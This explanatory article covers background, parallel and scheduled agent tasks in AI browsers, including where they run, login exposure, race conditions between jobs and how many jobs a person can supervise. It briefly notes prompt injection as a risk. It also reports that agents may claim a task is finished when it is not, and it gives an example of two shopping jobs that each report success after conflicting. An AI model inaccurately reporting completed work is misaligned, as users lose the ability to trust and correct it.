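# Background, scheduled and parallel agent tasks in AI browsers

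## What background, parallel and scheduled browser tasks are

A browser agent is an AI model that carries out a user's typed request, such as finding the cheaper of two weekends for a trip, by reading web pages, clicking, typing and navigating in repeated steps. Since mid-2025, several companies have built such agents into web browsers, including Perplexity in Comet, Opera in Opera Neon, Microsoft with Copilot in Edge, and Google with Gemini in Chrome.

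AI browsers increasingly let the agent keep working while the user does something else. Some can run several tasks at once, and some can start a task at a set time. These are all forms of asynchronous delegation, in which the user hands over a task and checks on it later instead of watching each step. People have long delegated work to each other this way, but it is new for browsers, which until recently did very little unless someone was clicking.

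### The agent's loop

All of these products run on the same cycle. The browser sends the model the user's request and the current page's text, buttons and form fields, often with a screenshot. The model picks one action, such as clicking a date field, and the browser performs it. The browser then captures the changed page, and the model uses it to pick the next action. The cycle repeats until the model determines that the task is complete or gets stuck. Opera (2025) similarly described its agent when announcing Opera Neon, saying that it plans the steps, executes them in the browser and adapts as conditions change.

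An agent differs from a macro, an older tool that replays a fixed series of clicks, because it re-reads the page. If a hotel site shows a cookie banner, the macro clicks in the wrong place, while an agent can read the banner and close it. But because an agent takes in whatever text a page contains, an attacker can place instructions in a page, email or document for the agent to follow, which is called prompt injection.

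A job Google used to demonstrate auto browse, its agent in Chrome, illustrates how long a browser task might take. 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* describes a user who wants to stay at a particular Chicago hotel on one of two July weekends. For each weekend, the agent has to look up the hotel price and search for flights on Expedia, then report which weekend is cheaper overall. In each of these four searches, the agent must open a page, enter a place, pick two dates, submit the form, wait, scroll and read a price. Suppose, for illustration, that a search takes eight turns of the loop and a turn takes ten seconds. The job then takes 32 turns and a little over five minutes. In Chrome each turn also includes a trip over the network, because the clicks happen on the user's device while the model runs in Google's cloud.

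Someone who knows the two sites might finish just as quickly by hand, so the agent saves time only if the user does something else while it works. Anyone who types a request into Comet can watch it search, reason and carry out the request. In IBM's *When my browser booked dinner and emailed my husband*, the engineer Chris Hay argued that this kind of interactivity gives users more control. A user who leaves gains time but gives up some of that control and some human oversight, which is a person's ability to know what an agent is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it in time.

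Tabs are one of two ordinary browser features that let a user leave an agent working. A browser can keep dozens of tabs open, and the pages in hidden tabs keep running while the user looks at another. Auto browse opens its own tab, marks it with a cursor and sparkle icon, and works there while the user visits other sites.

The other is the logged-in session, the state in which a website already recognises the user. When someone signs in, the site gives the browser a small piece of data, usually a cookie, which the browser sends back with every later request so that the user doesn't have to enter the password again. An agent working in the same browser sends the same cookie, so to the site, its clicks look like the account holder's. Opera presents this as a convenience, since its agent, Neon Do, works in the user's logged-in session and nobody has to share a password with a cloud service.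 That applies to a local browser, which runs on the user's own device with the user's logins. Other products use a remote browser, a separate one on the provider's servers.

### Background, parallel, scheduled

Companies tend to sell these features in a bundle, under names that do little to keep them apart.

A background task is a job the agent carries out while the user does something else, in another tab or away from the device. In the Chicago comparison, for example, the user could ask the question, answer some email in another tab and come back to a price. The agent takes the same steps it would take if the user were watching.

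Parallel tasks are two or more agent jobs in progress at the same time for one user. In a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana, a Perplexity spokesperson gave the example of asking an agent to send an email, add the cheapest tickets for a concert to a shopping cart, and find the best direct flight at a given date and time. Each job has its own goal, and each can finish, fail or need an answer at a different time. A single job spread over several tabs does not count as parallel tasks. The Chicago agent, for example, may have the hotel's site and Expedia open together, but it is working towards a single answer.

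A scheduled task starts automatically at a set time, and it is recurring if it repeats. For example, an agent might open a supermarket's site under a household's account at eight every Thursday evening and refill the cart with the same milk, bread and coffee. Someone sets this up once and may be driving or asleep when it runs, perhaps months later.

The user's absence changes how permission works. When the user is nearby, the browser can pause for a confirmation, in which the agent asks the user to approve a particular action. Auto browse goes further with purchases and social media posts, leaving the user to press the buy or post button. If the user isn't there to press it on Thursday evening, the job either ends with a full cart and no order or relies on a standing permission, which is an approval that covers later actions or runs without the agent asking again.

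A feature listed as "scheduled" may not be able to act in the browser, for example to fill a shopping cart. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity adds scheduled tasks feature for pro and enterprise users* describes a Perplexity feature that could run a basic search or a longer research job at set times. Comet users could also set up these jobs, but the jobs had no access to the open browser, so they amounted to scheduled searches.

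These features can be combined. Perplexity's background assistants for Comet ran in parallel from the start, and Search Engine Journal described them as working simultaneously and asynchronously, without active supervision by the user. A recurring task that starts while two other jobs are running and the user is away would be scheduled, parallel and in the background.

### From Opera Neon to auto browse

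The main products arrived within four months of one another. Opera released Opera Neon on 30 September 2025, at first to people invited from a waitlist. The browser organises work into Tasks, a misleading name because a Task is a workspace and need not contain any agent job. Each Task holds the pages and chats for one purpose, almost like a small separate browser, and its AI does not draw on the rest of the browser. Neon Do, the browser's agent, works inside a Task, where it can open and close tabs, shop, make bookings and apply for jobs. The user sees its actions in real time and can pause it or take over. In a takeover, the user operates the agent's page directly and can then hand the task back to the agent.

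Two days later, on 2 October, Perplexity opened Comet, which had been in limited release since 9 July, to everyone for free, as TestingCatalog's *Perplexity launches Comet AI browser worldwide for free* (2025) reported. Free users got a "sidecar", an assistant in a panel beside the page that answers questions about it and can navigate for the user. Subscribers to Max, the company's most expensive individual plan, also got the new background assistant. Its dashboard, which Perplexity's spokesperson compared to a mission control, let users check on each job, step in to send an email, or take over the work. They would get a notification when a job finished, and TechCrunch described the user as stepping away in the meantime.

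OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its own browser, Atlas, later the same month. Microsoft followed on 23 October with two additions to Edge. The first, Copilot Actions, is a browser agent in the full sense. Microsoft's *Meet Copilot Mode in Edge* (2025) gives unsubscribing from shopping newsletters and booking a restaurant table as examples of its jobs. The second, Journeys, groups the user's past browsing by topic so that the user can return to it, and suggests next steps. Journeys doesn't click or type while the user is away, so it isn't a background task, though it is easy to mistake for one because Microsoft launched it alongside Copilot Actions and both promise to save the user effort.

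Chrome came last, on 28 January 2026, and brought the idea to the world's most widely used browser. Google had previewed the agent the year before. Besides the Chicago trip, its main example was a themed party, for which auto browse identifies the items in a photograph, finds similar ones on Etsy and fills a cart for no more than $75. Google also listed routine errands, such as collecting tax documents, filing expense reports and checking whether bills are paid. These are probably a better guide to why people would want the feature, since they are long, repetitive and tedious to watch.

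According to company and press descriptions at launch, a person started each job in Opera Neon, Comet's background assistant, Copilot Actions and auto browse. The selling point was background work, to which Perplexity added parallel work. None of the launches involved scheduled tasks.

### How things stand in late 2026

Less than a year after that first wave, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* on 10 July that OpenAI would retire Atlas on 9 August. OpenAI moved the Atlas agent's abilities into a new ChatGPT desktop app, which has a built-in browser that can visit sites, log into accounts and download files. Agents can also complete tasks remotely in a second browser that runs on OpenAI's servers. Anyone studying browser agents therefore has to include programs that are not labelled as browsers.

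Perplexity kept Comet but changed what it costs to use the browser's agent. *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* (Cubbins, 2026) reported in September that the company had put Comet's control of the browser behind credits for Computer, a separate Perplexity product, and that paying subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan objected. The change seems to have begun earlier. *'Comet Has Been Gutted'* (The AI Downside, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who complained on 20 August that using the agent now required "very expensive credits". The site warns that Reddit complaints are a self-selecting sample, so they are weak evidence of how many subscribers minded, but they are better evidence of when the change reached users.

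Perplexity's Computer is a cloud-based agent that splits a goal into subtasks and assigns them to specialised agents built on different AI models. In *Perplexity Computer, Going Into 2027*, a review after nine months of near-daily use, Karo (2026) reports that Computer launched for Max subscribers on 25 February 2026, opened to Pro subscribers on 13 March, and went through three default coordinating models in its first 68 days. On 9 November, Perplexity gave paying Pro subscribers a weekly allowance of Computer use. This may have softened the complaint about Comet, though it is unclear whether the allowance covers control of the browser.

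It is less clear what happened to the original background assistant. Accounts from 2026 use other names for Perplexity's agents, chiefly Computer and, since 5 November, Teammates. There is no sign that Perplexity formally withdrew the assistant, and no good evidence that it still exists under its old name. Teammates is not necessarily the same product renamed. In *Perplexity launches Teammates AI agents for Max users*, Sugue (2026) reports that the user gives a Teammate a role, such as monitoring bug reports or researching a market, and the agent then plans the tasks, carries them out and returns the results for review. Kanchwala (2026), in *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work*, adds that each one has its own desktop and browser, and compares the product with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet. A standing role does not fit the definition of a scheduled task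 well, because it has no single starting hour and no natural end, and the user may never ask for any particular job within it.

At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft connected Copilot Cowork, its agent for workplace tasks, to Edge for Business, the company version of its browser. According to 凤凰网's *微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入* (2026), employees make a request in the browser's side panel and the agent works across several pages. Microsoft also announced a recorder, which Tróia (2026), in *Edge for Business vai ter gravador de tarefas com inteligência artificial*, describes as a way to automate repetitive web tasks with AI. After an employee performs a routine once in the browser, Cowork can repeat it and colleagues can share it. Microsoft planned to preview the recorder by the end of the year and had not said when either feature would reach the consumer version of Edge.

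Who may use an agent, and at what price, has moved as often as the features. Each row below holds only for its date.

| Product | Date | Who could use it | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opera Neon | September 2025 | Invited users from the waitlist | Paid subscription | Opera |
| Comet's background assistant | October 2025 | Max subscribers | $200 a month | BusinessGhana |
| Copilot Actions in Edge | October 2025 | Limited preview, US only | Free | Microsoft |
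| Auto browse in Chrome | January 2026 | Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, US only | Paid subscription, with a daily limit on agent actions | 9to5Google |
| Browser control in Comet | September 2026 | Users with Computer credits | Paid in credits | Cubbins |
| Perplexity Teammates | November 2026 | Individual Max subscribers, on the web | $200 a month | Kanchwala |
| Copilot Cowork in Edge for Business | November 2026 | Organisations with Microsoft 365 Copilot licences | Licence plus charges by usage | 凤凰网 |

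Credits make the cost of a single job hard to predict. Karo's newsletter, Product with Attitude, puts the price at $5 for 500 credits, or about a cent each, and values the 10,000 credits that come with Max every month at roughly $100. Karo worries much less about the price of a credit than about how many credits a task can use. A user who is watching can stop a job that gets stuck in a loop, but one who leaves it running in the background finds out only afterwards.

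## Where a background task runs

Whether a task keeps running after the user leaves depends largely on which computer its browser runs on. The AI model usually runs on the company's servers, so closing a laptop doesn't stop the model. But it can stop a browser running on the laptop, which leaves the agent unable to use web pages. The browser's location also determines which accounts the agent can use, because the cookies that keep someone logged in are stored in the browser that received them.

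An agent can work in a tab of the user's own browser, in a separate browser or window on the same computer, or in a remote browser. Some products use more than one of these and can move a task between them partway through.

### A tab in the user's own browser

In Chrome's auto browse, for example, the user types a request into the Gemini panel, reviews a plan and starts the task, and the agent then works in its own tab. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent can open any site that the user can, including sites where the user is already signed in, and can work across the user's open tabs. If a site requires a password and the user has given permission, Google Password Manager can sign in for the agent with a password saved in Chrome, without sharing it with Gemini.

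The agent doesn't need the user's mouse because a browser can deliver a click or keystroke directly to a page, even one in a hidden tab. The user's pointer stays where it is, and their typing goes to the page in front. When OpenAI released a Chrome extension for its coding agent, Codex, in May 2026, Neowin reported that Codex could work in several background tabs, using sites where the user was signed in, without taking over the browser. Opera Neon's agent, Neon Do, reads the DOM tree, the structured outline a browser builds to display a page, and doesn't use a pointer. Opera argued in May 2025 that reading the DOM tree makes the agent faster because it can take in a whole page without scrolling.

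The user and the agent can still interfere with each other because the website treats them as one account holder. If the user removes items from a shopping cart in one tab while the agent adds items in another, both are changing the same cart.

An agent that works in the user's own browser stops when the laptop goes to sleep, because the browser stops running and its pages can't respond to the model's next instruction. The user can work in other tabs while the agent continues, but the laptop has to stay awake.

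The other drawback is how much the agent can reach. Android Authority pointed out that many people keep their passwords, payment methods and browsing history in Chrome, and stay logged in to numerous accounts there. A misunderstanding or a prompt injection could affect any of those accounts. Companies restrict some of this access. Google aims to have the agent ask before it opens sites with highly sensitive financial or health data, and Opera blocks Neon's agent from high-risk pages such as banking sites, according to the *Opera Neon* entry in the AI Agent Index, an independent catalogue of AI agents.

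### A separate browser or window on the same computer

Some desktop apps, including ChatGPT's, contain a second browser for the agent, which runs on the user's computer but keeps its own cookies. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, this browser does not use the user's Chrome profile, so it starts without their existing logins, open tabs or extensions, though they can sign in to sites inside it. OpenAI recommends it for public pages and the Chrome extension for jobs that need an existing login. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* lists LinkedIn, Salesforce, Gmail and companies' internal tools as examples of where such a login is needed.

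Anthropic added a similar browser to Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in late August 2026. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* recommends it to people who want to hand off the web part of a task and keep working, since it doesn't touch their own tabs or logins. But when it first opens, it offers to import cookies from the user's ordinary browser. Banks, email services and sign-in providers are labeled and listed first, and every site is selected by default. Anthropic blocks high-risk sites and strongly advises against using the browser for financial accounts, but a user who accepts the whole list still gives the agent most of the logins that a separate browser would have kept from it.

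A Cowork session runs on Anthropic's servers, but its browser is part of the Claude desktop app, which has to stay open and online on the user's computer. According to MacStories' *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork*, the user can steer the browser from a phone while the app is running, but closing the app or turning off the Mac makes the browser unavailable.

Some agents also operate ordinary desktop programs, an ability called computer use. The agent takes screenshots, then clicks and types in the programs it sees. In its basic form, this takes over the pointer, so the user has to wait. Gangwar reported on 3 September that Claude could now do this work in the background on a Mac (*Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously*, 2026). OpenAI had brought background computer use to the Mac earlier in the year (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude’s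 computer use to run in the background on Mac*).

According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude works in background windows on macOS 15 or later, leaves the pointer and keyboard alone, and generally waits if the user is typing. Some tasks need the full screen. Claude asks before taking it over for the first time in each session, but may take it over again later in that session without asking. Claude first tries a connector (a direct link to a service such as Gmail), then a browser, and uses the screen, which is slower and more error-prone, only as a last resort.

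Anthropic does not explain how Claude clicks without moving the pointer, but Nous Research's *Computer Use* describes how another agent, Hermes, does it. Hermes reads the accessibility tree, a list of a window's buttons and text fields that operating systems maintain for tools such as screen readers. A driver then sends input to the program in the background, without moving the pointer or changing which window receives the user's typing.

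Background windows let the user and the agent work without sharing a mouse, but they separate the agent from very little. Anthropic warns that there is no sandbox, or protective barrier, between Claude and the user's applications. Claude asks for permission to use each application, but an action in one can open another. For example, if Claude clicks a link in an email program, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never gave Claude access to Chrome. Anthropic can hide the Chrome window from Claude, but the link will still open. The computer also has to stay awake with the Claude app open.

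### A remote browser

ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a separate computer that OpenAI operates, so the agent and the user don't compete for the pointer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a job can continue after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone. The agent can't see the user's open tabs, browsing history, saved passwords or existing logins, so any job that involves an account begins with a login.

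OpenAI initially did not let the cloud browser sign in to websites or complete payments, so a task that needed either step stopped. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reported that OpenAI added a sign-in form on 25 August 2026. When the agent reaches a supported login page, it pauses, and a second AI model checks the request for signs of phishing. The user then types the username and password into a form that sends them directly to the remote browser, where the model doing the task can't see them. The agent resumes in the logged-in session, and later tasks can reuse it until it expires.

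This doesn't always work. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, a reviewer tried the form the day after its release and couldn't get it to work in Safari on a Mac. Some sites' security measures prevented the login. On others, ChatGPT asked the reviewer to take over, but the interface froze or the login panel never appeared. On an iPhone, the reviewer logged in to a site with a plain username and password, and to Apple's affiliate dashboard after taking over and getting through several rounds of a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Both logins then carried over to the Mac. A single test so soon after release is a poor guide to how often logins fail now, but OpenAI still warns that some sites will block the cloud browser even when they work normally in the user's own browser.

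Sites block such visitors because a request from a company's server looks like it came from a bot. An agent in a local browser is much harder to spot. The AI Agent Index found that Neon identifies itself to websites as an ordinary browser, so sites can't recognize it that way. OpenAI's cloud browser, by contrast, attaches a cryptographic signature to each request, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. A website can check the signature against OpenAI's public key to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT. The site's operator can use the signature either to let ChatGPT in or to keep it out.

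### One booking in Gemini Spark

Google's Gemini Spark can use both a local and a remote browser, and can switch between them during a task. It launched in May 2026 as a cloud-based agent that could keep working after the user closed their laptop (Mangalam, *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords*). Until that summer, it could browse only remotely (Li, *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome to auto browse*). On 30 July, Google connected it to Chrome on the user's computer, starting in the US. *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026) presents this as a way to give Spark access to the user's logged-in accounts and saved passwords.

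Suppose someone in Boston asks Spark at half past five to book a Denver hotel room at a loyalty programme's member rate. The hotel and times are invented, but the steps follow Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*.

The user's laptop is open and Chrome is running. If Spark has never browsed on this laptop, Chrome asks for permission to connect. Spark also asks for confirmation, as it does for every browsing task. It then opens the hotel's site in Chrome, where the user is already signed in, so the site shows the member rates. If the login had expired, Spark could have used the saved password, with the user's permission. Meanwhile, the user answers email in another tab.

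Five minutes later, the user closes the laptop, and it goes to sleep with the half-finished booking open in a tab. Google says only that Spark "might" continue in a remote browser, so the task may stop. If Spark switches, it gets a new browser, which Google distinguishes from a cloud copy of the user's Chrome. Google doesn't explain how much of the work carries over. Spark may remember the dates and the chosen room, but the half-completed form was in the local tab, so Spark would probably have to fill it in again.

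The hotel's site doesn't recognise the new browser, so it shows the public rate and requires a sign-in for the member rate. The task stops until the user takes over the remote browser and signs in. If the user doesn't check until nine, the booking will have waited more than three hours, and the room may be gone. After the user signs in and hands the task back, Spark can continue up to the payment, which it leaves to the user.

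If the laptop had stayed open a few more minutes, Spark could have reached the payment step without that interruption. It might also have done so if the user had signed in to the hotel's site in the remote browser for an earlier trip, because Google saves that browser's cookies for later sessions. The same request can therefore succeed one week and stall the next, for reasons the user is unlikely to remember.

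Closing the laptop can cause the switch, and so can pressing the stop button in Chrome's side panel. After a stop, Gemini looks for another way to continue, which may be the remote browser.

### How Opera and Perplexity divide the work

Opera Neon runs different kinds of work on different computers. Neon Do acts in the browser on the user's own computer. Neon Make builds things such as reports, websites and small games on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on Opera's servers in Europe, and Opera says it keeps working when the user is offline. Someone could therefore ask Make for a research report and shut their laptop, but couldn't safely do the same after asking Do to book a restaurant, because Opera doesn't mention a remote browser that could take over, as Spark's can.

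Perplexity's newer product, Computer, runs tasks in an isolated cloud environment while the user is away, according to the company's *What is Computer?* In Comet, its older product, the ordinary assistant works in the browser itself, where it can use several tabs and asks permission before acting, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity upgrades Comet to multitask across your tabs*. BusinessGhana's October 2025 report on the launch of Comet's background assistant did not make clear whether jobs ran in the user's browser or on Perplexity's servers, so readers could not tell whether closing the laptop would end them.

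| Product | Date | Where it runs | Logins available to the agent | If the user's computer sleeps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Spark, local | July 2026 | User's Chrome | Those in Chrome, and saved passwords with permission | May switch to the remote browser | Google |
| Gemini Spark, remote | July 2026 | Google's servers | Those from earlier remote sessions | Continues until it needs the user | Google |
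| ChatGPT cloud browser | August 2026 | OpenAI's servers | Those from earlier cloud sessions | Continues until it needs the user | OpenAI |
| Claude's built-in browser | August 2026 | Claude app on the user's computer | Those the user imports or enters there | Browser becomes unavailable | Anthropic |
| Claude's background computer use | September 2026 | User's own programs on a Mac | Those in the programs the user approves | Stops | Anthropic |
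| Neon Do | September 2025 | User's Neon browser | Those in Neon | Not stated, but presumably stops | Opera |
| Comet's background assistant | October 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | BusinessGhana |

### Where the browsing data is kept

Someone who uses Spark in both local Chrome and the remote browser leaves data in two places. Chrome on the user's computer keeps the local cookies and history, and puts a Gemini icon beside the sites the agent visited. Google keeps the remote browser's data, including the user's login cookies. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) also lists screen captures and other page content among the remote browser data the company collects.

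Clearing Chrome's data does not remove the remote logins. To remove them, the user has to turn Spark off or delete the remote data in Spark's settings, which signs the remote browser out of every site. Google may also delete the data automatically. Spark can use the remote browser only if Keep Activity, which saves the user's chats with Gemini, is on, but turning Keep Activity off does not affect the remote browser's data. A user who expects it to erase everything may leave several accounts signed in on Google's servers.

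OpenAI does not store the passwords that users enter in the cloud browser's sign-in form, but the browser's saved cookies keep users signed in. The agent can return to an account without a password until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. Users can clear cookies for one site or for all of them.

Running the browser locally keeps cookies on the user's computer, but page contents still leave it. Opera's FAQ, *Neon browser AI*, says that Neon Do relies on AI models in the cloud and that page content goes to Opera's and OpenAI's servers, which delete it after 30 days. Cyprus Mail, reporting Neon's launch, wrote instead that Neon Do could navigate pages without sending information to external cloud services. Opera is the better authority on its own product, and an agent that uses a cloud model could hardly work without sending it page content.

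### Which arrangement is safer

Companies disagree about where background tasks should run, and each usually favours the approach it sells. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, compared OpenClaw to malware. OpenClaw is an agent that typically runs on the user's own machine with broad access to files, passwords and settings. Srinivas argued that Perplexity's Computer is safer because it runs remotely in a locked-down environment. Opera made the opposite case for Neon in May 2025, contrasting it with agents that depend on cloud machines holding the user's credentials.

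Srinivas is right that an agent on a remote computer can't damage files that exist only on the user's laptop, but the argument is weaker for accounts. Perplexity also advertises that Computer connects to services such as Gmail, Outlook and Slack, and an email sent by mistake does the same harm wherever the agent runs. Opera is right that a local browser keeps cookies off other companies' servers, but that browser may be logged in to all of the user's accounts.

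The number of accounts a background task can reach probably matters more than where it runs. A remote browser signed in to one airline exposes much less than a Chrome profile someone has used for ten years. That advantage shrinks as the remote browser saves more login sessions to spare users from signing in each time.

Users don't always choose where a task runs. ChatGPT decides when to use its cloud browser, although OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains that people can select the built-in browser or Chrome in the desktop app. Claude uses the browser the user prefers. If that one is unavailable, Claude tells the user and continues in the other, asking first only if the user requested a particular browser by name. A task meant for the built-in browser, which has only a few logins, could therefore continue in Chrome with access to all the user's logins, and a user who is away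 might not see the message until the task is over.

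## Running several tasks at once

Perplexity upgraded Comet's ordinary assistant in November 2025 so that it could work in several tabs at once, for example to compare flight deals on different sites. TechRadar reported that in Perplexity's internal tests, successful task completion rose by 23% over the previous version. This figure is hard to interpret without the old success rate, since a rise from 40% to 49% and a rise from 75% to 92% would both be 23% improvements. The upgrade also made the assistant better at sticking with long jobs, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from working in several tabs.

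The assistant is still doing one job, no matter how many tabs it opens. In the Chicago trip comparison, each of the four searches took about 80 seconds under the earlier assumptions. Running all four at once could let the agent collect the prices in about 80 seconds instead of more than five minutes, and the user would still have only one answer to check.

Several agents can also work on parts of the same job. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tested this on programming, where a main agent can start subagents to work on parts of a program. On ten randomly chosen tasks, Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 95.5 with subagents and 90.7 with a single agent, but using subagents cost 3.1 times as much. The gain came from the hard tasks. In longer runs with another coding agent, the advantage of using subagents could disappear when an edit broke code that other parts of the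 program relied on. Four price searches don't depend on each other in that way, so a browser user would mostly gain speed.

Comet's background assistants, which Perplexity had launched a month before the upgrade, handle separate jobs. The company's example was an email, concert tickets and a flight, which give the user three results to check. These jobs are separate only if the flight has nothing to do with the concert. If the user is flying in for the concert, the cheapest tickets may be for the night after the return flight. When one request depends on the result of another, it is better to ask for both as one job.

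### Opera Neon's Tasks

In Opera Neon, the AI in each Task can access only the pages and chats collected there. This should keep Neon Do, the agent, from confusing the dates of two trips planned in separate Tasks, and it reduces how much of the user's other material a malicious page in one Task could steal.

It is less clear whether two Neon Do jobs can run at once in different Tasks. When Opera released Neon in September 2025, it wrote that users could call on Neon Do at any time within a specific Task. This could mean that Neon runs several agents at once, or equally that it runs a single agent wherever the user last started it. Neon Make runs on Opera's servers, so it is more likely to be able to run alongside a Neon Do job.

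Two agents running in separate Tasks could still interfere with each other on a website. Both would presumably use the user's logins and reach the same shop under the same account. Each would see only its own Task and would have no sign of the other.

### What parallel jobs share

Two jobs under one login can interfere with each other, just as a user and an agent can, because websites usually store a cart or calendar with the account rather than the tab. Even jobs with separate tabs, instructions and AI models can change the same record. Programmers call the resulting problem a race condition, in which the outcome depends on which process acts first.

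Suppose a user starts two jobs at 2:00, one to book a dentist appointment and one to book a car service, each for a time when the user is free on Thursday afternoon.

| Time | Dentist job | Car service job |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | Reads the calendar: Thursday is free from 1:00 to 5:00 | Reads the calendar: Thursday is free from 1:00 to 5:00 |
| 2:02 | Chooses a one-hour appointment at 3:00 | Chooses a drop-off at 3:30 |
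| 2:03 | Books it and adds it to the calendar | Fills in the garage's form |
| 2:04 | Finished | Books the drop-off and adds it to the calendar |

Each agent followed its instructions and chose a time that was free when it checked, but the user is now double-booked at 3:30.

Errors in a shared cart can be harder to notice. Suppose one job orders the week's groceries with a $75 limit while another adds a birthday cake from the same supermarket. The groceries come to $70, then the second job adds a $30 cake and reports that it has finished. The grocery job finds that the total is now $100, removes the most expensive item, which is the cake, and also reports success. Google warns that even a single auto browse job may add the wrong quantity to a cart or report that it is done when it isn't. Two jobs sharing a cart can cause the same errors even if neither agent misreads a page.

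The surest way to prevent both mistakes is to run the jobs one after the other. The car service job would then read a calendar that already showed the dentist's appointment. If the jobs have to overlap, each agent can read the calendar again just before it books. At 2:04 the second agent would have found the dentist's appointment and chosen another time. This shortens the risky period from minutes to seconds but doesn't remove it. Making a tentative calendar entry before the agent starts looking for appointments would also shorten that period. For shopping, a browser that isn't signed in to the supermarket normally has its own guest cart.

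The user may not catch the conflict even if the browser asks for confirmation. Chrome is meant to ask before it submits a form or schedules an event, but each question concerns one job. A dentist's appointment at 3:00 and a drop-off at 3:30 each look reasonable alone, so the user would have to remember the first while approving the second to notice the conflict.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, suggests a rule that would cover this case: an agent should never hold two conflicting commitments. Foster doesn't expect the AI model to follow such rules reliably, and would enforce the important ones with a small, trusted program outside it. In a browser, that program could record which accounts each job is changing and make a second job wait if it needs the same account. The paper is a perspective piece and doesn't test the idea. Opera and Google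 don't mention such a check in their descriptions of Neon and auto browse.

For an experiment in *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 programmers who run several coding agents, and 14 had experienced agents making overlapping or conflicting edits. The researchers' tool, also called ParallelPilot, looks for conflicts before any agent starts. It runs tasks in sequence if they would change the same file or if one needs the result of another, and it runs the rest in parallel.

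Programmers can also give each agent its own copy of the code and merge the copies later, though one developer told Long and colleagues that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks in order would have. Running parallel tasks is harder for browser users because they can't work on a copy of a website's data, such as a dentist's appointment book, and merge the changes later.

### How many jobs the browser allows

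In the second half of 2026, Google let Google AI Pro subscribers request up to 20 multi-step auto browse tasks a day, and subscribers to the more expensive AI Ultra up to 200. Google also limits how many tasks can run at the same time but does not publish the number. Chrome shows a message when users reach the limit.

The Ultra allowance is larger than one person could easily use without parallel tasks. At a little over five minutes each, 20 jobs like the Chicago comparison would take about an hour and three quarters if run one at a time, and 200 would take almost 18 hours. Running four at once would cut the time for 200 jobs to about four and a half hours, but the user would still have 200 results to check.

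### How many jobs one person can supervise

Robotics researchers studied a similar question in the early 2000s, when they wanted one person to control several robots. They called the number that a person can operate effectively the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculated it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is roughly the time a person must spend on the robot to get it working well again. Dividing interaction effort by the sum of the two gives the share of a person's time that one robot uses, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

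fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues expressed the same idea with the formula (neglect time / interaction time) + 1. The ratio is the number of other robots a person can attend to while the first one works alone, and the 1 counts the first robot.

In a browser, neglect time is roughly how long an agent can work before it finishes, gets stuck or needs an answer. If neglect time is six minutes, and the user then needs one minute to read the agent's question, remember the job and reply, the fan-out is 6/1 + 1, or 7.

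A person with seven such jobs would spend every minute answering agents. That may be acceptable for a professional drone operator, but people use background tasks to free up time. With three jobs, the user would spend three minutes out of every seven on them and get a question every two minutes and twenty seconds on average. Studies of operators have found that performance drops significantly when people are busy more than 70% of the time, a limit that would allow the user four jobs.

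The calculation also assumes that questions arrive one at a time and that the user notices each one immediately. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a drone spends waiting for attention:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each job waits one minute before the user attends to it, the fan-out falls from 7 to 6/(1 + 1) + 1, or 4. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another or hasn't noticed that it needs help.

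Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting with 12 people, most of them military officers or trainees, who each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. Waiting in a queue took 35 seconds on average, while waiting for the operator to notice a problem took 264 seconds. Of all delays, including the time operators spent working out a solution, waiting for the operator to notice made up 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Taking waiting into account reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software supported the operator. Only three people used each version of the software, so these percentages are rough, but the difference between the two average waits is large enough to take seriously.

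More automation did not remove the delays. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, yet the predicted fan-out still fell by 36%. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes, but operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. This suggests that, in a browser, making sure the user sees a notification may help more than letting them reply faster.

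Jobs also differ in how long they can be left alone. For mixed teams of robots, Crandall and colleagues checked whether each robot's neglect time was long enough for the person to attend to all the others. Suppose a hotel search can run alone for ten minutes, a grocery order for six and an expense form for two. The hotel search and grocery order each need one minute of attention, and the form needs two. The user can just manage all three, because attending to the hotel search and grocery order takes the full two minutes that the form can be left alone. Adding another job that needs a minute of attention would be too much, even if that job could run alone for an hour.

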